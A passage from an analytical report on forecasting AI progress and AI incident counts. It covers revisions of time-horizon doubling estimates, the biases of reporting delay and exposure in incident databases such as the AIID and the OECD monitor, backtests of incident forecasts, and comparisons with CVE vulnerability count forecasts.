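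### Changing the doubling time by judgement

The AI Futures Project's revision in early 2026 is an example of forecasters correcting a trailing baseline when the data leave the growth rate uncertain. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortens this to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Over a year, the horizon would grow 8-fold under Kokotajlo's new estimate and 6.3-fold under Lifland's, instead of 4.5-fold.

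They gave three reasons. METR's new task set showed faster growth than the old one, newly tested models had continued the fast trend since 2024, and the two had re-examined the doubling time implied by existing results. Only the second depends on new models. The first is a change in measurement, and the third is a change in how they read old data.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland adopted METR's fastest rate, the one since 2024. In doublings per year, Kokotajlo's estimate is halfway from METR's full-history rate to the fast one, and Lifland's is 36% of the way. A forecaster could get similar estimates by weighting the two rates by probability, although neither described doing this. Both estimates will be too slow if the fast rate continues, but they will overshoot less than the fast rate would if growth falls back.

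Partly because of the revision, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon such an AI would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's trend can't be used to test that change, because the change concerns what an AI with a given horizon could do in practice.

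Judgement can also lead forecasters to estimate slower growth. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), surveys of Anthropic staff implied that coding speed had risen from 1.25 to 4 times normal in seven months. The gain over normal speed would then have grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and its final estimate was 5 months.

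Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a revision that works much like a tracking signal. Two models released in late 2025 did better than the author expected, but this was only weak evidence, since some models are bound to be large jumps. When Opus 4.6 also beat expectations, the author made a larger revision.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project guesses that extending quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone. Lifland still adjusts the group's model by judgement. The earlier version had a median forecast of December 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown errors in the model. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate, but he was judging it against another forecast because the event hadn't happened.

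### Why do people forecast too low?

An outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the revenue miss in the 2025 survey, and a low growth forecast accounts for the other half. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion, so the outdated figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure, while actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold from its December level, which made the forecast too low by a further factor of 1.40. Many respondents said they had extended past growth of two to three times a year, so their forecasts lagged in the same way a trailing baseline does.

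Benchmark forecasts also follow the latest number closely. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% too low before o3 and around 10% too high afterwards. This could be anchoring, but a well-informed forecaster would also have raised their forecast after such a jump in the score. The two groups of respondents may also have differed in other ways. To isolate anchoring, a survey could randomly assign respondents to see different stretches of the same history. One participant in Steinhardt's contest suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had lowered forecasts, but nobody tested this.

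The experts' answers about time horizons suggest that they expected a slowdown. They gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, even METR's slowest trend reaches eight hours in August 2027, so experts who relied only on an old average would have given an earlier date. Their medians of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030 imply a doubling time of about seven months until the end of 2026 and at least two and a half years after that.

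One weakness of that comparison is that one question asked for a value at a fixed date and the other asked for the date of a fixed value. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which experts answered very differently depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year for a given probability. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute changed its description of one of the panel's results after critics objected that it presented a prediction of other panelists' answers as a plain probability.

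Expecting a slowdown can make a forecast more accurate. It brought Steinhardt's MATH forecast much closer to the outcome, and respondents would have done better on SWE-bench Verified if they had expected a larger one. A general habit of underestimating change can't explain the 2022 tournament's results on both AI and climate technology, because people expected too much change in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both subjects, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen.

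Chance is harder to rule out. In the 2025 survey, four of the five benchmark outcomes were above the median forecast. If the outcomes were independent and each was equally likely to be above or below the median, at least four of the five would land on the same side 37.5% of the time. Links between the benchmarks make this more likely, because one strong model can raise several scores at once. Minerva's methods, for example, looked likely to improve scores on both MATH and MMLU.

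The superforecasters' results from 2022 are harder to attribute to luck. The probability of all four AI outcomes happening can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, however closely they are linked. That limit is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI in 2022, but the evidence that the experts were too is weaker. Both groups made their forecasts just before several years of unusually fast progress, so we can't tell from their errors whether their forecasts would also be too low in a slower period.

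## What moves an AI incident count besides the number of incidents?

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark and check the score. Nobody can rerun a year of AI incidents, so forecasters have to work with the cases that someone noticed, wrote about and entered in a database. A recorded count is the product of three factors:

recorded count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share recorded so far

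Only the middle factor describes how dangerous the systems are in use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both warn that raw counts mix the three factors together. The table shows four ways an invented monthly count could double.

| What changes | Uses, in millions | Incidents per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded count |
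|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 30% | 60 |
| Use doubles | 200 | 2 | 30% | 120 |
| Each use becomes riskier | 100 | 4 | 30% | 120 |
| Reporting improves | 100 | 2 | 60% | 120 |
| Use quadruples and becomes safer | 400 | 1 | 30% | 120 |

A forecaster who sees only the count can't tell these four changes apart, and a break test would flag the same month in each case. Smaller changes can also combine. The AIID's count rose by 55% in 2025, which could have happened if each of the three factors grew by just under 16%.

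If the share of incidents that gets recorded stays constant, it cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, even if its size is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues therefore compare growth in harm with growth in exposure, and call a trend unclassifiable when the estimates are too uncertain. If the share is constant and exposure doubles, a 55% rise in the count means 22% fewer incidents per use. But exposure is often a guess. If it had grown only 1.3-fold, incidents per use would have risen by 19%, and if it had tripled, they would have fallen by 48%. The recorded share may not be constant either. Daniel Atherton of the AIID told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

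### Reporting delay

Even if reporting habits never change, the database contains a smaller share of incidents from recent months because some haven't been added yet. In the next example, the true monthly count rises by 4 each month, and the last column shows the counts a forecaster would see at the end of month 6.

| Month | Eventual count | Share in so far | Recorded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100% | 80 |
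| 2 | 84 | 95% | 80 |
| 3 | 88 | 85% | 75 |
| 4 | 92 | 70% | 64 |
| 5 | 96 | 50% | 48 |
| 6 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The eventual counts average 90, so with complete data a six-month average would be 14 below month 7's count of 104, which is the ordinary lag. The recorded counts average only 63, so the forecast is too low by 41, and reporting delay accounts for 27 of that. Carrying average growth forward gives an even worse forecast of 20, because the recorded series falls by 10 a month.

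The usual remedy is a nowcast, an estimate of what the recent count will be once the late reports are in:

nowcast = observed count / share usually recorded by that age

If a month has 60 recorded incidents and 70% are usually in by then, the nowcast is 60/0.7, or about 86. The smaller the share, the noisier the result. If each incident has the same independent chance of being in, the standard error is roughly

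√[nowcast × (1 − share) / share]

This is about 6 incidents in the example. For month 6 in the table, the nowcast is 100 and the standard error is about 15. Abraham and colleagues limit the problem by never multiplying a month's count by more than five, although this leaves the nowcast too low if fewer than a fifth of the incidents are in the database so far. A nowcast also can't estimate incidents that will never enter the database, such as those nobody reports.

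The forecaster has to estimate the usual shares from past delays. Recent data make delays look too short, because an incident from last month can be in the database only if its delay was a month or less. To correct for this, Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, compare the number of incidents that had a given delay with the estimated number that happened long enough ago for a delay of that length to be observed. No such method can directly measure delays longer than the database's history.

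### When the correction fails

Nowcasts go wrong when reporting delays change. Suppose the forecaster still assumes that the 60 incidents recorded so far are 70% of the final count, and so estimates a total of 86. The final count will be 120 if the true share has dropped to 50%, and only 67 if it has risen to 90%.

Sangari and Dallal found such changes in records of cyber incidents at US companies. They fitted a model with two groups of delays, short and long, to successive two-year windows. The average short delay was under 60 days until early 2016 but had reached about 140 days by early 2018. Their correction turned a recent fall in the raw counts into a rise. They say the rise fits insurers' reports much better.

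They also tested how well the model predicted late reports. Using the counts known in December 2017, they forecast how much each month's count would grow over the following year. The forecasts were close for older months and too low for recent ones. When they repeated the test a year later, the forecasts were generally too high, except those for the newest months, which were close. Raising the second set of forecasts to correct for the errors in the first would have made most of them worse.

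*Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (Xu, Sun and Zhao, 2024) reports a more extreme case (IBNR is an insurance term for "incurred but not reported"). Of the 91 data breaches in its figures for January 2022, only 5 came to light in the same month. For December 2022, 155 of 272 did. Dividing December's 155 by January's share would have given a nowcast of about 2,800 breaches for December.

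Insurers commonly use the chain-ladder method, which assumes that late reports will increase the counts for recent months in the same proportions as they did for older ones. In Xu and colleagues' test, its root mean square error was 26.1, compared with 3.0 for their model, which lets the pattern change over time. Two other versions of the chain ladder had errors of 7.2 and 7.5. At the end of 2022, the database contained 1,309 of that year's breaches. Their model estimated that the total would reach 1,722, and it eventually reached 1,681. This is a good result, but it comes from a single year. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it gives a total of 859 incidents for 2018 to 2023, about half the number its own table implies for 2022 alone.

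Reporting delays have changed for AI incidents too. According to Abraham and colleagues, deepfake incidents from before 2019 were often reported several years late, while those since 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days. Those delays run from the incident to the date of a report. The AI Incident Database's Reporting Lag page also stops at the first published report, so it leaves out the time before an editor adds the entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes downloadable snapshots of the database. A forecaster could measure the full delay by checking how each month's count grew from one snapshot to the next.

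### A check against mandatory reports

California's records of self-driving car collisions are much more complete than the AIID's. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

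The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Assuming a two-month delay in the AIID raised the correlation to 0.20, but no shift of up to six months in either direction made it statistically significant. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The study describes this period as 85 months, but its dates span only 74.

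Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies track epidemics:

- no evidence of incidents
- rare incidents
- rapid, uncontrolled growth
- a persistently high level without effective controls
- a persistent but contained problem
- rare incidents under effective controls

A formula assigned the phase from each month's level and recent trend. The phases from the two series matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

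(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Sparse data explain part of this. In 46 months the AIID had no incident at all, while California always had at least one collision, so the phases couldn't match. In the other 39 months, they matched 13 times.

The PELT algorithm also found different breakpoints in the two series. It found three in the AIID's and five in California's, with only February 2021 and November 2024 appearing in both. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the Californian data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Self-driving incidents in the AIID rose slightly over the next six months, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of media coverage.

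The two sources also cover different events. California's contains collisions involving test vehicles in the state. The AIID series also includes incidents elsewhere, incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, and one in which the navigation app Waze was implicated during a wildfire. The low correlation therefore means that the AIID count is a poor guide to Californian collisions, but it doesn't mean that the AIID entries are wrong.

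Abraham and colleagues used mileage data to estimate the trend in self-driving incidents per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID listed 39 self-driving incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, not greater risk, accounts for the incidents.

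That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The trend has a p-value of 0.27, so a slope at least this steep would arise about a quarter of the time even if the true rate were constant. With 39 incidents across two periods of equal mileage, a conventional test would detect a fall in the rate only if it were almost half. The calculation also divides incidents from many places by miles driven in California. Dividing the mandatory collision reports by the same mileage would avoid that mismatch.

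Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more out of the AIID than a formula can. By reading the entries and leaving out Tesla's, they identified three points when the amount of driving changed: Waymo's first Californian incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They don't report having a separate panel try this without seeing the Californian figures. The exercise therefore shows that the entries contain useful clues, but not how reliably experts would find them.

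### Deepfakes and a weak measure of exposure

Nobody records how many deepfakes (fake images, voices and videos) people make, so there is no equivalent of the miles driven used to calculate car crash rates. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars that users had given to eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

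The AIID lists 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. The monthly count stayed close to zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. Abraham and colleagues used a model to predict each month's count from stars, searches and a smooth trend over time, then measured how far the actual count was above or below the prediction. In this adjusted series, the main break comes in March 2022, about a year before the surge.

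The earlier date depends on very little data. From October 2021 to December 2022, the AIID had only 0.7 deepfake incidents a month, or about ten in total. With different half-lives for the stars, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. With a lower penalty, PELT split the rise into two steps, in October 2021 and in January 2023, close to the surge in the raw count. Abraham and colleagues also rejected the best-fitting model setting because it left too little variation for PELT to work with, though they report that the overall pattern held under other settings.

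GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't show whether the user ever made a deepfake, and people who use commercial apps may never visit GitHub. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but they write in their appendix that Roop set off the 2023 surge.

The weakness matters most at the end of the series. Between February and September 2025, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier segment, but the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average because the exposure index had risen so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the index had simply grown faster than the count. The trend was also uncertain, and their forecasts for the following year were 2.6, 8.8 or 16.4 incidents a month, depending on the model.

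### The AIID and the OECD monitor

The AIID's editors combine submitted reports about the same event into one entry, while the OECD's monitor collects news automatically. The two also define incidents differently, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The AIID counts near harms as incidents, while the OECD requires actual harm and calls potential harm a hazard. For example, the AIID lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, but this would fit better as a hazard under the OECD's terms.

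The AIID's count rose 55% in 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues show that monthly numbers in the OECD monitor, with incidents and hazards combined, have also been rising. The OECD's six-month average was 326 in January 2026, about eleven times the AIID's 2025 average of 30 a month.

The two trends therefore move in the same direction, but these figures don't show whether they move at the same rate, because one compares whole years and the other is a moving monthly average. Even close agreement would be weak evidence that harm had increased, because both databases depend on the news and a burst of media interest in AI could raise both counts.

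Entries can also differ greatly in how much harm they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harmful conversations they described rose from 2 to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases and three were reports of safety tests, so most of the increase probably came from the other three, which described wider patterns. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A forecast of the number of entries would miss nearly all of this increase.

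### Editors, definitions and software

A database that relies on human editors can grow only as fast as they can work. Suppose 40 valid submissions arrive each month and the editors can process 30. The database gains 30 entries a month even if submissions are rising, and the queue grows by at least ten a month. If the editors then double their capacity, new entries jump to 60 a month until the queue is empty and fall back afterwards. When entries are counted by the date they were added, this looks like a spike in incidents. If the forecaster counts them by the date of the incident instead, the extra entries raise the counts of past months.

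Paeth and colleagues, who include AIID editors, give no figures for the editors' capacity or backlog. Outsiders can get some idea from the AIID's website, which has a submission queue and a calendar showing who submitted reports each day. The calendar could show, for instance, whether a jump in the count came from one unusually busy contributor.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident and when it happened. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It could count as one incident or as one per family, and it has no clear start or end date. Investigations that group a dozen or more car crashes raise the same problem. If editors began to split such cases, the count would rise even if no additional harm had occurred.

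A new definition can have the same effect. The AIID keeps a separate category of "issues" for harm that hasn't yet occurred or nobody has detected, and Paeth and colleagues planned to align it with the OECD's definition of hazards. If that moved cases between categories, the incident count would jump or drop on the day the definition changed. As with METR's new tasks, a forecaster could join the old series to the new one if the editors applied both definitions to the same sample of cases.

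Automated sorting makes such revisions easier and probably more frequent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify AIID entries by the type and severity of harm. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. The models tested also varied in how often they gave the same answer when run repeatedly on the same incident, from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. The project plans to reclassify the whole database with a newly chosen model and revised instructions. This won't change the total number of incidents, but it could change the number in any category for every past year. Abraham and colleagues also used an automated classifier to pick their self-driving and deepfake incidents, so their series could change in the same way.

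Late additions to past years distort comparisons in a more regular way. Suppose the database has 90% of a year's incidents by the following spring and all of them a year later, and that two successive years each end up with 300. In the spring after the second year, the forecaster sees 300 and 270, an apparent fall of 10%. To avoid this, she can use old snapshots to compare each year's count as it stood the following spring.

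### What new reporting duties would change

Governments have begun to require companies to report some AI incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act will give providers of high-risk systems 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the kind of harm. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which adopts California's definition, takes effect in 2027.

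These laws may not add much to public counts at first. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state requires public disclosure and that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish its reports. The state laws also cover only a few developers and the most extreme events. The public databases would record an incident reported under these laws only if it became known another way, such as through a lawsuit or a news story about an investigation.

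If authorities published the reports and database editors added them, the count could jump without any change in the number of incidents. Raising the recorded share of incidents from 30% to 60% would double the count. The increase would also be uneven across categories. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AIID suggests that governments start with AI security incidents. If they did, that category would probably grow faster than the others, even if security hadn't worsened.

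Reporting deadlines would also make nowcasts based on old reporting delays too high. Suppose 70% of a month's incidents used to be recorded after a given delay, and a deadline raised that share to 95%. Then 60 recorded incidents would mean about 63 in total, but a forecaster still using the old share would expect 86. She could avoid this by keeping incidents known only from mandatory reports in a separate series, with its own delays and baseline, starting on the day the reporting duty takes effect.

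## How accurate have forecasts of AI incident counts been?

Stanford HAI's AI Index gives AIID totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, which allow a small test of the simplest baselines. According to the previous year's AI Index, as cited by the security blog RockCyber, the 2024 count was 56.4% higher than the 2023 count, so the 2023 count was about 149. A forecaster could have used the 2023 and 2024 counts to make any of these forecasts for 2025.

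| Baseline | Forecast for 2025 | Miss against 362 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 2023 and 2024 | 191 | 47% too low |
| 2024 count repeated | 233 | 36% too low |
| Same increase again (84 incidents) | 317 | 12% too low |
| Same percentage growth again | 364 | 1% too high |

The first two forecasts fall far behind, as averages of levels must when a count grows by half every year. The last one is almost exact, but mostly by luck. Suppose the expected count really does grow by a constant percentage, and the recorded counts follow a Poisson distribution around it. The growth baseline squares the 2024 count and divides by the 2023 count, which magnifies the noise in both. The standard deviation of its relative error is roughly

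√(4/233 + 1/149 + 1/362) = 0.16

Even a forecaster who was right about the growth should therefore expect to miss by around 16%, or nearly 60 incidents. The chance of coming as close as the forecast of 364 did is about 3%, and would be smaller if incidents come in bursts.

The forecast's accuracy also depends on which copy of the data she used. One dataset built from the AIID in late 2025 has 149 incidents for 2023 but only 215 for 2024, probably because it leaves out incidents that nobody had yet classified by type of risk. With those counts, the same calculation gives 310, 14% below 362.

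Growth in incident counts barely changed in 2025, from 56% to 55%, so that year didn't test how accurate the growth baseline is when the trend changes. The baseline's forecast for 2026 is 562 incidents. If growth halves, the count will be about 462 and the forecast will be 22% too high.

### A model with a hinge in 2021

The dataset with 215 incidents for 2024 comes from a project that a small team began at a forecasting hackathon in November 2025 and wrote up in January 2026. The team fitted a Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a random draw around an expected value. In this model, the expected value grows by a constant percentage each year, but that percentage can change in 2021. The team also gave recent years extra weight, allowed the curve to bend slightly elsewhere, and added a rule that stops the forecast from falling in its first year. A second model divides the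 total among seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation and deliberate misuse.

For comparison, the team used a baseline that multiplies the average count over the last three years by the average recent growth. The team then backtested both methods on three years, each time using only counts from earlier years.

| Year | Recorded count | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | Within about 3 of the count |
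| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The model's average absolute error was 15.7 incidents (10.6%), and the baseline's was 26.4 (14.3%). The baseline's 2022 entry can be calculated from these averages and its other two errors.

The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. Over those first two years, the model's average error was 18 and the baseline's was about 12. The root mean square error over all three years makes the model look better, at 18 compared with 34, because of the baseline's one large miss in 2024.

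That miss follows from how the baseline is calculated. When a count grows by 50% every year, the average of the last three years is only 47% of next year's count. Multiplying that average by one year's growth raises it to 70%, so the baseline is 30% too low every year while growth stays steady. In 2024 it was 74% of the actual count. The growth baseline that did so well in 2025 is a fairer comparison. Repeating the growth from 2022 to 2023 gives 227 for 2024, which is 12 too high, while the regression's forecast was 11 too low. On this evidence, the regression is barely more accurate than a one-line calculation.

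The model also benefited from hindsight. The team put the hinge in 2021 after seeing that the counts had climbed from about then, and kept it there for every backtest. The hinge couldn't affect the forecast for 2022, because there were no counts after 2021 to fit. For the 2023 forecast, there was only one year of data after the hinge, and that year's count was still below 100. A forecaster working in early 2023 would have had little reason to include a hinge at all.

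The prediction intervals have a similar problem. The team adjusted a setting for uncertainty about growth until, at 0.686, the 90% intervals contained the counts for all three test years. With the setting near 0.60, they missed the 2023 count. Since the team chose the setting to fit these outcomes, this coverage isn't evidence that the intervals will hold in other years. Even three unseen years would tell us little, because intervals with a true coverage of 70% would contain all three counts about a third of the time.

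### The projection for 2030

The model's median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. The 90% interval for 2030 runs from roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team summarised this as a 6- to 11-fold increase within five years, using a baseline of 215 incidents. They list 215 as the count for 2025 in the write-up, but as the count for 2024 in their backtest. Measured against the model's median for 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

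The interval is also narrow for a forecast five years ahead. Starting from 302, the count would have to grow 33% to 53% a year to fall within it. The last two yearly rises in the AIID count reported in the AI Index were both above that range. If the count grew 55% a year from 362, it would reach about 3,200 in 2030, well above the interval, and if it stopped growing, it would stay far below. The team acknowledges that incidents would probably level off once people had fully adopted AI, and that the model doesn't account for this.

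The projection's median for its first year was 302 incidents, 17% below the AI Index's later count of 362. Some of the gap comes from the different datasets, since the team's total for 2024 was 8% lower than the AI Index's. Scaling 362 down by the same proportion gives 334, which makes the forecast 10% too low. That error is fairly small, but the team made the forecast in November, when most of the year was over. Repeating the previous year's growth on the team's own data would have given 310, which is slightly closer.

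The forecasts for individual kinds of risk look weaker than the forecast for the total. Incidents involving malicious use rose from 39 in 2023 to 83 in 2024, yet the model predicted a fall to 76 in 2025. For social, economic and environmental harm, it predicted a jump from 4 to 20. Both predictions probably come from a step that blends each category's recent share with its long-run share and with an equal split among all seven categories. This makes the forecasts for small categories more stable, but it lowers the forecast for a category that has just surged.

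Deepfake incidents suggest that the forecast for malicious use was much too low. Abraham and colleagues found a monthly rate for February to September 2025 that adds up to about 106 deepfake incidents over the eight months. The comparison isn't exact, because some of these may belong under misinformation, for which the forecast was 64 incidents. The backtest scored only the yearly totals, so it couldn't have revealed this weakness.

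The team also says that one person compiled half the reports in the database. The recorded count therefore depends partly on how much time that person spends compiling reports, which forecasters can't predict from trends in AI use.

### What is known about 2026

The growth of the AIID gives a rough idea of the pace in 2026. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues. On 14 May 2026, its founder gave a total of 6,173 reports in a talk at the US standards agency NIST, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). The database had gained about 870 reports in seven months, a rate of nearly 1,500 a year.

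Estimating incidents from reports requires a guess at how many reports each incident gets. At the old average of 4.4, the database was adding about 340 incidents a year, slightly fewer than the 362 recorded for 2025. But new incidents have had less time to attract coverage and may have fewer reports each. At 2.7 reports per incident, the same number of reports would match the growth baseline's forecast of 562 incidents for 2026, and at 5 it would match the 298 forecast by averaging 2024 and 2025. Some of the new reports are also about incidents from earlier years. The reports are therefore not yet enough to tell which baseline is better.

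McGregor told the same audience that nowcasting incidents is possible "but also super hard".

One early result comes from the OECD monitor, which recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. If its six-month average of 326 includes January, the previous five months averaged 304, so a baseline using those months would have been 30% too low, though a trailing average is always too low at a peak.

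People's forecasts can differ widely from simple baselines. *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, asked how many healthcare entries the OECD monitor would have for February to May 2026. The count for the same months was 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025, a rise of 75%. Averaging the two years gives 81, and repeating the growth gives 180. On the question's first day, forecasters put a 72.5% probability on a count between 105 and 134, a rise of at most 30%, and only 2% on 165 or more. First-day forecasts may come from only a few people, but like the experts' forecasts of time horizons, they predict slower growth.

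Abraham and colleagues' three deepfake forecasts for the year after September 2025 will be another test, but any early score will be provisional because some incidents will be reported late.

### Software vulnerabilities

Security researchers have much the same forecasting problem, but far more data. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public catalogue of known software flaws, each with its own number. It gains more than a hundred times as many entries a year as the AIID, and its count also depends on who looks for flaws and who records them. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, publishes yearly forecasts of the count.

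FIRST forecast 45,505 new CVE entries for 2025, according to the trade publication DRJ. Partway through the year, the automated dashboard CVEForecast estimated 46,886 (SC Media, 2025). Sources differ on the actual total, with Trend Micro (2026) reporting 48,185 and Quinn (2026), in *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*, reporting more than 49,100.

| Forecast for 2025 | Number | Miss against 48,185 | Miss against 49,100 |
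|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 count repeated | About 40,000 | 17% too low | 19% too low |
| FIRST, early 2025 | 45,505 | 6% too low | 7% too low |
| CVEForecast, during 2025 | 46,886 | 3% too low | 5% too low |

FIRST's forecast had less than half the error of the last-value baseline. FIRST reports an error of 7.48%, which is consistent with the higher outcome. The dashboard's forecast was more accurate still, but part of the year's count was already known when it was made. The dashboard also used whichever of several models had the lowest error over the previous six months. Its reported monthly error of 4.8% is probably too low, because a model selected this way has usually been partly lucky.

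The count jumped in 2026. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) compares the first four months of the year with a February forecast that he attributes to FIRST.

| Month | Forecast | Actual | Actual above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | 4,283 | 28% |
| February | 3,320 | 4,420 | 33% |
| March | 3,651 | 5,930 | 62% |
| April | 3,564 | 5,660 | 59% |
| Total | 13,873 | 20,293 | 46% |

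Gamblin divides the excess by the forecast. Dividing it by the outcome, as the other comparisons here do, makes the forecast 32% too low. He thinks January's gap was small enough to be ordinary variation, but sees its widening in March as a sign of structural change. After refitting an exponential smoothing model to daily counts up to the end of April, he raised the forecast for the year from 43,757 to 65,632.

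The original 43,757 is an odd figure for a FIRST forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that FIRST's published median in February was 59,427. The lower figure would have meant a fall of about 10% from 2025, although SC Media says the count had risen every year since 2017. The lower figure is also within 1% of the average of the 2024 and 2025 totals, so whatever model produced it, it lagged the trend as a trailing average of levels would.

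News reports conflated the two forecasts. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the 46% excess alongside the median of 59,427, but a count 46% above that median would reach about 87,000 for the year. Spreading 59,427 across the months in the same proportions as Gamblin's lower forecast gives 18,800 for January to April, only 7% below the actual count. The published forecast was therefore about as accurate so far as the one for 2025, while the lower forecast was far too low.

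The jump came largely from changes in recording. GitHub published 4,313 entries in the first four months, up from 785 a year earlier. GitHub had expanded its team and was assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had previously listed only under its own numbers. The security company VulnCheck went from 26 entries to 837. Gamblin writes that these two organisations account for almost all of the excess over the forecast, but their combined increase of 4,339 is about two thirds of it.

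He also expects the growth at GitHub to level off once it has worked through its old entries. A growth baseline fitted to early 2026 would keep projecting the catch-up growth after the catch-up had ended, as a 2020 baseline for language models' compute would have done.

AI's part in the rise is less clear. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. In Gamblin's data, AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1% of the total up to April, though he expects the share to become significant later in the year. Even a correct forecast of the count would be a poor measure of danger. Gamblin expected fewer than 1% of the entries he projected for GitHub and VulnCheck from May to December to need urgent attention because attackers were already using the flaw or were fairly likely to.

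With about 49,000 independent entries a year in the catalogue, random variation would move the total by only about 0.5%. Nearly all of a 7% error must therefore come from other causes, such as changes in how many flaws people find and record. The AIID's total is subject to the same kinds of change, and it also has random variation of about 5% because it includes only 362 incidents.

FIRST responded to this uncertainty with a much wider range. Its 2025 range was 41,000 to 50,000, about 10% either side of the central forecast, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). Its 90% interval for 2026 was 30,012 to 117,673, or about half to twice the median. The count would have to fall by more than a third or more than double in a year to be outside that interval. The interval easily contains Gamblin's revised total, but it would also have contained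 a repeat of the 2025 count.
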